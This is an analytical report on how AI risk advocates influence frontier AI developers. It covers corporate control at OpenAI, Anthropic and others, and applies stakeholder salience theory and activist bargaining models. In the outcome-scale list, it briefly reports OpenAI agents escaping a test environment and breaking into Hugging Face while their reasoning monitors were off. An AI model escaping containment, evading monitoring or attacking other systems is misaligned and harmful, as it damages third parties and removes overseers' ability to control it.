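# What makes AI risk advocates matter to the decisions of frontier developers

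## Who decides at frontier AI developers, and who tries to influence them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. Many researchers, including some who work at these companies, think more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. An AI risk advocate is a person or group, inside or outside a frontier developer, who presses it to act on such risks. Advocates' requests range from fairly modest measures, such as outside testing before a release, to stopping development.

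Either way, they are trying to change a decision that somebody else makes. Management scholars would call them stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect a firm's pursuit of its aims or who is affected by the firm. A campaign group that has no contract with the firm and owns none of it is a secondary stakeholder. Managers hear more claims than they can act on, and the priority they give one stakeholder's claim over others is called its salience. The standard theory explains salience by power, legitimacy and urgency.

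### Who can make or block a decision

Executives make most of the decisions about what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026. Each chief executive answers to a board of directors, which answers to whoever elects it. One or two people effectively choose the directors at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

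Alphabet's annual report for 2025 put the voting power of its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, at about 52.7% and acknowledged that this lets them elect every director. Both sit on the board, and the company's proxy statement listed them and Pichai among ten candidates for election (Alphabet, 2026). At Meta, Zuckerberg is founder, chairman and chief executive (Meta, 2026). *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the responsible-investment network PRI, says that shares with extra votes give him more than 61% of the total. A proposal to end the arrangement failed in 2026 with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, about two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favor.

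Musk's position is even stronger. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its share sale, Musk picks a majority of the directors through a special class of shares and the rest through the combined vote. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts his share of that vote at 85.1%.

It is harder to tell who decides at OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside its owners' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It has this power despite owning a minority of the stock. At the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

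The Foundation also houses a Safety and Security Committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general secured terms that let the committee halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and that bar the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog that tracks OpenAI's legal commitments.

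This check is formidable on paper, but almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, including Altman, and Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The same group noted in an earlier update that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but that its right to fire them is not exclusive. OpenAI's own summary omits the second point.

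Anthropic splits control between a Long-Term Benefit Trust and a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, while the co-founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote fills the other three, as Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their class of shares has no vote on general matters.

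Members of the public have been able to buy voting shares in Anthropic since November 2026, but the company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). However, if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders.

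That leaves the trust as the main formal check on the founders. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust so that trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees appoint their own successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, which votes only on certain matters. They may therefore have some formal say in a dispute between the founders and the trust, but only if they support the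 founders.

### What developers could lose

Voting control protects founders from shareholders but not from the other people they need, and the companies differ a good deal in this respect.

Anthropic needs money and computing hardware on a scale that few companies ever have. It raised nearly $120 billion before fees from its share sales in November, but it has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year, by Zinner's reading of the final prospectus. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a smaller figure of $417 billion, which covers future leases. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses the rent. A supplier could therefore use its contractual rights to hurt Anthropic in a way no protester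 can, although Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used them as pressure.

Some of those suppliers are also rivals. Google sells Anthropic computing capacity and owns Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns xAI, collects $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic for computing, according to Axios. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, so SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. OpenAI relies on outside investors too, and is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, so they are less vulnerable if investors become nervous.

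All five developers need researchers from a small pool. Alphabet tells investors that its success depends on key technical leads and highly skilled staff whom it might fail to keep. Developers also need customers, whose executives can sit on their boards. OpenAI's two newest directors both run companies that Not For Private Gain described as significant OpenAI customers. The effect of reputation is harder to measure. In a 2026 NBC News poll, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, American voters' net view of AI was worse than their net view of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. That is bad for developers mainly because voters are also their recruits and customers.

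Developers also need government permission for some decisions. OpenAI restructured only after making 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It also now faces fines under California's SB 53 if it breaks the safety framework it wrote to comply with that law. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Alphabet says legal action against it could force it to change its products or even sell parts of its business.

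Some of these dependencies push against caution. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills has to keep selling better models, and a delay hurts it more if a competitor benefits. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

### Who the advocates are

Few advocates control any of this money, hardware or permission themselves. What they want varies as much as what they can reach.

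PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, and Stop AI opposes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, takes a similar position; its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Watchdogs such as Not For Private Gain accept that the companies exist and check whether they keep their promises. Policy groups and think tanks lobby for laws. Outside evaluators such as METR test models, often with the developer's cooperation. Safety staff inside the companies work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and argue with their colleagues about releases.

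For most of its history, the field strongly preferred to influence developers from the inside. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the close ties between advocates and developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers five years later. Yudkowsky then introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff call the result an elite-led project and contrast it with mass movements such as the climate movement.

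Advocates stayed quiet because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build the technology they were worried about. Transformer argued that this fear was not paranoid, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The closeness between advocates and developers also bothered some insiders. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, compared it to people alarmed about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

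Public campaigning picked up from 2023, when Yudkowsky warned in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives some of the motives. Advocates had won a US executive order on AI in 2023, but the next administration rescinded it, and the industry had begun to spend heavily on elections. By 2025 a handful of people were on hunger strike to protest against the developers. The protests remain small (a March 2026 march on Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most), and some in the field still think a popular movement would do more harm than good.

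### Two strategies and four kinds of result

A confrontational strategy harms a company's interests, or threatens to, without its consent, through means such as protests, boycotts, hostile publicity and lawsuits. An insider strategy works through a position or relationship that the company accepts, such as a job, a board seat, an advisory role or a contract to evaluate models. A polite letter from an outsider with no such position or relationship fits neither category.

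Some acts combine an insider's position with public pressure. When staff sign an open letter criticizing their employer, people listen because the signers work there, and the letter hurts the company because it is public. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding is in a similar position, and risks not being invited to test the developer's models again.

To compare what these strategies achieve, it helps to sort results by how much the company actually gave up. A four-level outcome scale does this. OpenAI supplies an example of each level, all drawn from Not For Private Gain's account and OpenAI's description of its structure:

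1. **A reply.** In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and admitted that the monitors meant to read the agents' reasoning had not been running. Neither statement bound it to anything.
2. **A promise.** In the 2025 restructuring OpenAI agreed that, within a year, a second director would serve on the Foundation's board and not as a voting member of the company's. Ten months later it had yet to name one.
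3. **A changed practice.** OpenAI did make that arrangement for Kolter, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.
4. **A change that costs money or speed.** In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

Studies of campaigns in other industries usually count concessions, meaning a company's public agreement to all or part of a demand. A concession reaches only the second level until somebody checks what the company did afterward. It may be a symbolic response, which is a statement, report or committee that answers criticism without changing the criticized practice. The fourth level is the most informative because companies rarely give up that much just for appearances.

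The attribution problem is that a company may make a change its critics asked for, even a costly one, for reasons of its own. Advocates had wanted slower training for years before August 2026, but OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Its agents had just attacked another firm, that firm had gone to law enforcement, and OpenAI's preliminary tests suggested that its next model might reach the most dangerous level for cyberattacks under its own framework. Criticism may have had a small influence, but it is hard to believe it was the main reason.

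It is harder to tell who influenced OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, after earlier plans to end that control. OpenAI said it decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Of these, only the attorneys general could have gone to court. But campaigners had also been urging them to act, so people who never met with the company may deserve some of the credit. OpenAI's one-sentence explanation doesn't show how much each group mattered, and a company has its own reasons to say that it listened rather than that it had no choice.

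Observers can also underestimate insiders, because public records tend to miss their successes. When a safety researcher talks a manager out of a risky release, there is no release for the public to see, whereas a protest is photographed whether or not it changes anything. If insiders claim such successes, outsiders have little means of checking.

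## Stakeholder salience theory: power, legitimacy and urgency

The public record rarely shows whose pressure changed a company's decision, so a theory that predicts whom managers will listen to is useful. The best-known one comes from *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997). The paper had more than 12,600 citations by March 2019, according to *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019), which reviews 57 studies that test or revise the theory.

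Mitchell and colleagues wanted to fix a practical problem with the usual definition of a stakeholder, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave in 1984. The definition is so broad that, for a company that might cause a global catastrophe, it covers everybody. Managers can't attend to everybody, and the definition doesn't explain how they choose.

Stakeholder salience theory holds that the more of the attributes of power, legitimacy and urgency managers think a stakeholder has, the more salient that stakeholder is to them. The theory mainly describes whom managers pay attention to rather than whom they should, so an advocate can be completely right about the dangers of AI and still have low salience.

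### What the three attributes mean

Power is the ability to get a firm to do something it would not otherwise do. Mitchell and colleagues took three bases of power from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power rests on force, utilitarian power on money and other material resources, and normative power on symbols such as prestige and public esteem. The boundaries are a bit blurry. Mitchell and colleagues treated a fired worker's lawsuit as utilitarian power, while Khurram and colleagues list litigation as coercive.

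Legitimacy is the shared perception that a stakeholder or its claim is proper by a society's norms. Mitchell and colleagues distinguished it from power. Minority shareholders in a closely held company have a legitimate claim but little power to enforce it, whereas a corporate raider has power that the current managers consider illegitimate. People who bought Anthropic's stock in November 2026 are in much the same position as the minority shareholders, since the founders' single share normally outvotes them on general matters.

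Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention. A claim is urgent only if the claimant finds delay unacceptable and the matter is critical to them. A matter can be critical because they own assets tied to the firm, feel attached to it, expect something valuable from it or have a lot at risk.

AI risk advocates mostly appeal to what people could lose. If they are right, that includes everyone's life, which makes their claim about as critical as a claim can be. They have more trouble showing that it is time-sensitive. The catastrophe they warn about may never happen, and nobody can say when it would, so a manager can agree that the stakes are enormous and still put the matter off until after the next release.

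In each case, salience depends on what the manager perceives. A group may not know it has power, or may choose not to use it. Managers can also overestimate or underestimate a group, although Khurram and colleagues found almost no research on how often they do. For example, a chief executive might not learn how many researchers would quit over a decision until they quit.

### The seven classes of stakeholder

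In the basic model each attribute is either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Somebody with no attributes is not a stakeholder at all. Mitchell and colleagues named the other seven:

| Class | Attributes | Predicted salience | Example from Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Fired employees who could sue or go to the media |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | Schools and soup kitchens that receive company donations |
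| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone picketer outside a chemical company |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Owners and major creditors with seats on the board |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | Alaskans living near the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | Environmentalists who spike trees to stop logging |
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy, urgency | High | Shareholders who forced out top managers in 1993 as stock prices fell |

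Companies set up investor relations and personnel offices to deal with dominant stakeholders, while demanding stakeholders are more likely to deal with building security. The picketer in the table carries a sign saying that the end of the world is coming and that Acme Chemical is the cause. Mitchell and colleagues expected Acme's managers to find this person intensely irritating and to give the claim little consideration. They compared such stakeholders to mosquitoes buzzing in managers' ears.

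This example is uncomfortable for AI risk advocates, some of whom stand outside offices with a similar message. But some staff at frontier developers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, whereas presumably nobody who runs Acme thinks its chemicals will end the world. Those staff may find the claim on a protester's sign reasonable and still ignore the protester.

Later researchers accounted for this by separating the claim from the claimant. Khurram and colleagues credit the distinction partly to Eesley and Lenox, who also tested the theory on data from activist campaigns. The standard illustration is climate change. Greenpeace's reputation and the case for acting both affect how managers receive its call for action, and doubts about the greenhouse effect carry less weight when they come from oil and coal companies. Santana (2012), whom Khurram and colleagues also discuss, added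 the legitimacy of the stakeholder's behavior. Managers can stop listening to a respected group with a reasonable demand if they find its methods outrageous.

### How stakeholders gain an attribute they lack

Mitchell and colleagues thought stakeholders could move between classes. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Local residents, seabirds and marine mammals had legitimate and urgent claims against Exxon but little power over one of the world's largest companies, so Mitchell and colleagues classed them as dependent stakeholders. The state government and the courts took up these claims and supplied the missing power, which made the residents definitive stakeholders.

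The African National Congress (ANC), which fought white minority rule in South Africa, took a longer route to becoming a definitive stakeholder. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as starting out as a demanding stakeholder of the companies operating there. Its claim was urgent, but it had no power, and the country's rulers did not accept it as legitimate. When it turned to force, it became a dangerous stakeholder but still not a definitive one. It then gave up coercion, gained legitimacy, and appealed as a dependent stakeholder to investors and others who could put pressure on multinational companies. It eventually won a national election.

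On this account, the ANC still had two attributes after it replaced force with legitimacy, but it gained influence because legitimacy brought allies whom force had put off. However, the ANC suspended its armed struggle only in 1990, whereas General Motors and IBM announced in 1986 that they would leave South Africa. Foreign investors evidently did not wait for the ANC to renounce force. The case illustrates the theory's terms, but it is weak evidence that a group must give up coercion before it can win powerful allies.

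The evidence is better on how weak groups use the power of others. Zietsma and Winn (2008), in *Building Chains and Directing Flows*, studied a 24-year conflict in British Columbia, Canada, over clearcutting (felling every tree in a large area). They conducted 69 interviews between 1996 and 2004, 52 of them with forest company executives and managers, and collected about 5,000 newspaper articles. The main target was MacMillan Bloedel, the province's largest forest company.

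Environmentalists began by protesting at company offices and blockading logging sites, and some of the more radical ones spiked trees, sabotaged equipment and burned a bridge. These actions got plenty of media coverage but much less attention from the company. One executive told Zietsma and Winn that when protesters set up a blockade, "we could go and get an injunction to stop them cold." The environmentalists also formed a mutually useful alliance with First Nations, the indigenous peoples of the area, who had legal standing because of their unsettled claims to nearly all the forest land.

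Zietsma and Winn call such arrangements influence chains. A campaign group might persuade the public, which influences stores, which then press their suppliers. If one chain fails, perhaps because the government won't act, the group can try another through a labor union. The targeted company can use the same links in reverse by persuading the intermediaries to pressure the campaigners. MacMillan Bloedel defended clearcutting for years before announcing in 1998 that it would phase the practice out.

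A group can also supply urgency to a stakeholder that already has power and legitimacy. Khurram and colleagues describe how campaigners pushed Dutch financial institutions to press a company, IHC-Caland, over its operations in Burma. The financiers had always been able to do so, but now they regarded the matter as pressing. News coverage can also create urgency overnight, and urgency is probably the easiest of the three attributes for an advocacy group to provide.

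### Five people an AI developer might hear from

The theory is easier to judge when applied to particular people. The classifications below are this report's own application of the theory, not findings from a study of AI executives, and two managers at the same company might disagree about any of them.

A hunger striker outside a developer's office who demands that it stop building more advanced AI is a demanding stakeholder, like Acme's picketer. The urgency is obvious, but the striker can't make the company do anything, and most managers probably regard the demand as unreasonable. If respected scientists endorsed it, managers might begin to see it as legitimate, and the striker would become a dependent stakeholder. To become definitive, the striker would also need power, perhaps through an ally among the company's major customers. Heavy press coverage could bring some normative power by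 making the company look callous. But if managers saw that pressure as blackmail, the striker would be classed as dangerous without having threatened anybody, which suggests that the label is a poor one.

A respected academic who publishes a general critique of a developer's safety testing is a discretionary stakeholder. Managers may think the critique is fair and never act on it. The academic could become a dependent stakeholder by tying the critique to a particular model due for release next month. An appointment to advise a regulator that can block the release would add power. The classification is less clear for a famous academic whom reporters call whenever something goes wrong. Such an academic already has some normative power, which comes from the same reputation that makes the critique legitimate.

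A state attorney general can sue a company and has the legal authority to do so. This combination of power and legitimacy makes the office a dominant stakeholder even when it has no active complaint. Opening an investigation with a deadline would add urgency and make the office a definitive stakeholder. A court ruling that the office had no authority over the matter would take away much of its power.

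OpenAI's 2025 restructuring fits this pattern imperfectly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won concessions from the company, but it was OpenAI that needed to finish the deal. Mitchell and colleagues define urgency by how badly the claimant needs an answer, so their theory doesn't obviously account for the leverage a claimant gets when the company is in a hurry.

A group of researchers whom a developer can't easily replace is also dominant. They have utilitarian power because they can withhold their work, and legitimacy because managers generally accept that senior staff may have opinions about it. A joint threat to resign before a certain release would add urgency and make them definitive. They would lose power if the company could hire substitutes or automate their work, and they would have little if each complained alone. If they sabotaged a training run instead of threatening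 to quit, they would keep their power and urgency but lose legitimacy, and managers would treat them as dangerous.

A person who credibly threatens violence against employees is a "dangerous" stakeholder in the theory's terms. If nobody believes the threat, the person is only a "demanding" one. Mitchell and colleagues were uneasy about calling dangerous people stakeholders at all. They included them because managers who fail to recognize a danger can't prepare for it, and stressed that recognizing it does not mean accepting the claim. In principle the person could become a "dependent" stakeholder by renouncing violence and winning respect for the claim, as the ANC supposedly did, but this seems very unlikely for an individual who has just threatened a company's staff.

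Insiders and confrontational advocates thus tend to lack different attributes. Researchers and invited evaluators usually start with legitimacy but have difficulty convincing managers that an issue is urgent without seeming disloyal or losing access. A hunger striker can easily show urgency but needs either a claim that managers find reasonable or an ally who can harm the company's interests.

Insiders may have a further advantage that the original theory leaves out. Driscoll and Starik, whose work Khurram and colleagues review, proposed proximity as a fourth attribute, arguing that managers pay more attention to people who are close to them. Other researchers have suggested frequency of contact. Both ideas favor colleagues over outside critics, but neither had been properly tested when Khurram and colleagues wrote.

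### Problems with counting attributes

These examples show a weakness in the basic model, which predicts moderate salience for the attorney general, the key researchers and the person threatening violence because each has two attributes. Managers would surely pay attention to all three, but they would negotiate with the attorney general and the researchers and report the violent person to the police. Salience is supposed to mean the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claim, and a company that doubles its security budget is prioritizing the threat without giving any priority to what the person wanted.

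Power, legitimacy and urgency probably don't deserve equal weight, but researchers disagree about which matters most. A 1999 survey of 80 chief executives, by two of the researchers who proposed the theory and a colleague, found that urgency was among the best predictors of salience. Parent and Deephouse (2007), as summarized by Khurram and colleagues, compared cases and ranked power first, then urgency, then legitimacy. They also found that utilitarian power mattered more than coercive or normative power. If this holds at AI developers, a cloud supplier or a team of researchers should count for more than a critic with a large following.

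Neville, Bell and Whitwell proposed the most thorough revision of the theory in 2011, which Khurram and colleagues discuss at length. They argued that urgency doesn't help to identify stakeholders, because wanting something badly doesn't give anyone a stake in a firm. Urgency may still affect which stakeholders managers answer first. Under this revision, Acme's picketer would not count as a stakeholder unless the claim had moral force. Eesley and Lenox had argued similarly that a stakeholder's urgency is just willingness to use power and so belongs under power.

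Khurram and colleagues disagree slightly with both arguments. They think the urgency of the claim and the urgency of the claimant both matter and are hard to separate. They treat persistence, assertiveness and the resources a group puts into a campaign as signs of urgency. This seems right for a group deciding whom to approach at a company and how often, but it is less convincing for a hunger striker, whose total commitment managers may see as a reason not to negotiate.

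The 2011 revision also narrowed legitimacy to moral legitimacy, meaning a judgment that a claim is right. If managers call a supplier legitimate only because they need what it sells, the theory counts the supplier's utilitarian power twice, once as power and again as legitimacy. Under the narrower definition, Anthropic's need for Amazon's and Google's computers would not by itself make those companies legitimate. Khurram and colleagues accept most of this argument, but they would keep room for a reputation for honesty and wisdom, which is distinct from both utilitarian power and moral legitimacy. An outside evaluator's standing with a developer depends heavily on such a reputation.

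Jones, Felps and Bigley proposed in 2007 that moral legitimacy carries more weight in companies with a culture of concern for others, and that power carries more weight in companies with a self-interested culture. Many people joined frontier developers because they were worried about AI, so moral arguments may have more influence there than at an average company. But this is a guess about the developers' culture, which large financial commitments could change.

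Neville and colleagues also argued that attributes come in degrees. A yes-or-no model puts a state attorney general and an investor with one board seat in the same class, even if one could stop a deal and the other could only complain. Mitchell and colleagues recognized that attributes vary, but their seven classes don't reflect this. Measuring degrees would be more realistic, but researchers would then have to decide how much legitimacy makes up for a lack of power, which they can avoid when they simply count attributes.

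### Power as dependence

Frooman (1999) gave power the leading role, as Zietsma and Winn note. He drew on resource dependence theory, which explains power by asking who needs whose resources. A stakeholder can withhold a resource or keep supplying it with conditions attached, and can do either directly or through an ally. Frooman proposed that the balance of dependence determines the choice:

- If the firm needs the stakeholder but the stakeholder doesn't need the firm, the stakeholder can directly threaten to withhold the resource.
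- If they need each other, the stakeholder will attach conditions, because a cutoff would hurt both.
- If the firm doesn't need the stakeholder, the stakeholder must work through somebody the firm does need.

His example of indirect pressure was an environmental group that asked consumers to boycott StarKist tuna. The group bought too little tuna to matter to the company, but consumers bought enough.

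Frooman's approach makes more specific predictions about AI companies than the seven classes do. SpaceX and Anthropic need each other, so SpaceX would presumably attach conditions to the computing it sells Anthropic rather than cut it off. Irreplaceable researchers with offers from other companies can threaten to leave. PauseAI supplies nothing developers need, so Frooman would expect it to seek allies among voters, customers, employees or officials.

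The firm's own power matters too. Khurram and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to a company's ability to push back. MacMillan Bloedel's injunctions are an example of that ability.

Zietsma and Winn object that power-based accounts don't explain how groups that start with no power ever get any. Consumers could already hurt StarKist, but somebody had to persuade them to do it. A legitimate claim gives an ally a reason to help, and an urgent deadline gives the ally a reason to help now. On this reading, the three attributes don't simply add up, because power moves the company, while legitimacy and urgency help a weak group persuade allies to use their power on its behalf.

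### Telling salience apart from outcomes

Even high salience doesn't guarantee real change. In a survey that Khurram and colleagues summarize, Mattingly (2007) found that firms cooperated more with stakeholders who had power and legitimacy, and communicated with those who had urgency. On the outcome scale, an advocate with urgency alone might therefore get a reply but little more.

Bundy, Shropshire and Buchholtz (2013) offered a different explanation for empty responses. They proposed that managers judge an issue by whether it affects the firm's goals and whether it affects the firm's identity. They expect a symbolic response if only one is true and a substantial response if both are. For example, a developer that prides itself on safety might publish a thoughtful essay about a distant risk, but change its procedures if the risk also threatens a major contract.

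Managers may also overlook people who ought to matter. Tashman and Raelin (2013), in *Who and What Really Matters to the Firm*, argue that salience should depend not only on managers' perceptions but also on how stakeholders see the situation and what society expects, because managers have limited attention and sometimes gain from ignoring people. This is a reasonable way to decide whom a company should listen to, but managers' perceptions, even when wrong, are still a better guide to what the company will do in the short term.

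The most serious danger in using the theory is circular reasoning, because no outcome can prove the theory wrong if the outcome determines how stakeholders are classified. OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control. An observer could conclude from this that the attorneys general were definitive stakeholders, then cite that status to explain the decision. If OpenAI had gone ahead with its original plan, the same observer could have said that the attorneys general lacked urgency.

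Some published tests come close to this problem. Khurram and colleagues count David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) as support because managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and urgency. But a settlement is an outcome, and managers may settle a claim they consider trivial because settling costs little. Asking managers directly whom they prioritize avoids that difficulty, but a manager who has just called a stakeholder important may rate it as powerful and legitimate to be consistent.

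A fairer test would record the attributes before the decision, using facts that don't depend on how it turned out. For the attorneys general, that could include their legal authority over the restructuring and any deadlines they had set. Researchers would also need to measure salience separately, for example from executives' calendars or internal messages, and repeat the measurements as circumstances changed. Khurram and colleagues found only one study, written by two of them, that tested how the relationship between attributes and salience holds up over time.

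Executives at frontier developers are unlikely to hand over their messages, except perhaps in a lawsuit. Even perfect measurements of salience would leave out how much a developer would lose by agreeing to a demand. A chief executive could put an advocate's demand at the top of the agenda, spend a week on it and then refuse, because a six-month delay would hurt the company more than anything the advocate could do.

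## Bargaining models: when giving in costs a firm less than resisting

A chief executive who takes a demand seriously still has to compare the cost of agreeing with the cost of refusing. Economists model this comparison in the study of private politics, which covers attempts to change what firms do by pressuring them directly instead of through law. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) gives a standard model, in which a campaign consists of a demand, a promised reward if the firm agrees and a threatened harm if it refuses. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) builds another, simple model and tests its predictions on environmental campaigns against American firms from 1988 to 2003.

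The firms in these models generally care only about profit. That is a crude assumption about a frontier developer, but it shows what pressure could achieve even if advocates persuaded nobody at the company.

### From choosing a target to carrying out the threat

In Baron and Diermeier's model, an activist group prefers to target a firm that is likely to respond and would lose a lot by resisting, on an issue with strong public support. The group then asks the firm to improve on its current practices, so a firm with better practices faces a higher demand. Balsiger (2014) similarly observes in *Managing Protest* that once a firm makes commitments, activists can hold its managers to them. An AI developer that advertises its concern for safety may therefore attract more pressure than one that never mentions it.

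Some firms are too hard to threaten directly. In the model in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016), radical groups take on harder targets than moderate groups do, and groups may reach the hardest targets through those firms' suppliers and distributors. Alphabet is presumably a harder target than a developer that depends on outside investors, because it has advertising revenue.

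The group then decides how much to threaten and how much to offer. Threats have an advantage because the group must deliver a reward when the firm agrees, but must carry out a threat only when the firm refuses. Suppose that threats and rewards are equally difficult to arrange, and that there is an 80% chance the firm is the type that responds to them. In one worked version of Baron and Diermeier's model, the group then does best by threatening four times as much harm as it offers in reward. Rewards also make an industry more profitable, which can attract investment, so an advocate who wants less AI development might hesitate to send customers to even the most careful developer.

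The firm can agree, refuse or fight back. If it fights, Baron and Diermeier model the campaign's chance of success as θh / (θh + f), where θ is public support, h is the harm the group threatens and f is how hard the firm fights. If θ is 1 and h equals f, the chance is one-half. Doubling public support raises it to two-thirds, while doubling the firm's effort lowers it to one-third. Firms that seem likely to give in face more aggressive campaigns, so they also have a reason to appear unwilling to compromise.

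After a firm refuses, the group must decide whether to carry out its threat, even though doing so is now expensive and may not change anything. The group might give up if this were its only campaign, but if it plans more, it has a reason to follow through, because otherwise its next target won't believe its threats.

Hudson and Lusk (2004), in *Activists and Corporate Behavior in Food Processing and Retailing*, asked what happens when a firm can't tell which groups would actually protest. They wanted to explain how the animal rights group PETA, with a budget of $13 million, got its way with McDonald's, which had about $40 billion in sales. PETA objected to the small pens used by the company's egg suppliers, and McDonald's gave in before PETA had done much protesting. In Hudson and Lusk's model, groups that would never protest can win concessions because other groups would. But if too many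 groups bluff, the firm stops making offers, and the serious groups have to protest to get anything. An AI risk advocate who makes empty threats may therefore make developers less likely to concede to advocates who would follow through.

### Two demands on an AI developer

The basic condition is that a firm concedes when

*pH* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the campaign succeeds, *H* is the harm it would do to the firm if it did, and *C* is the cost of conceding. The table applies this to two demands on an AI developer. All the numbers are invented.

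| | Publish a safety framework | Pause training for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of conceding (*C*) | $5 million | $4 billion |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Harm if the campaign succeeds (*H*) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected harm (*pH*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Firm's best choice | Concede | Refuse |

The same campaign is easily enough to get the firm to adopt the framework, but far from enough to get it to accept the pause. With a 10% chance of success, advocates would have to threaten more than $40 billion of harm to make the pause worthwhile for the firm.

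Hudson and Lusk add the chance *s* that the group is serious and the cost *K* of defending against a protest, so the condition for giving in becomes *s*(*pH* + *K*) > *C*. If the developer thinks the group has only a 20% chance of being serious, the expected harm falls to $4 million and it refuses to publish. If fighting the campaign would also cost $10 million, the expected cost of refusing rises to $6 million and it publishes. Whether the developer gives in to a small demand can thus depend on fairly subtle judgments about the group, but none of these adjustments changes the result for the pause.

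The developer may also have a cheaper option than conceding or refusing. Balsiger calls one such option sidestepping, and gives the example of Walmart donating more to conservation programs after environmental groups criticized it. Suppose publishing an essay about AI risk costs the developer $100,000 and cuts the campaign's chance of success from 10% to 4%. The total expected cost is then $8.1 million, which is worse for the company than publishing the framework but much better than pausing or saying nothing. A profit-seeking company would therefore respond to the demand for a pause symbolically, by publishing an essay.

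The threat of a law that could force a company to pause does not by itself solve this problem. If there is a 10% chance of being forced into a $4 billion pause, the expected cost is $400 million, much less than the cost of pausing voluntarily. A company gains by acting early only if the law would be considerably worse for it than what the advocates want, or if acting early makes the law less likely.

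Confrontational advocates mostly try to raise *p* and *H*. Insiders can also lower *C*, for example by drafting the framework themselves or designing a safety test that takes a week instead of a month. This may be one of insiders' main advantages, though it probably helps more with tests and frameworks than with a long pause.

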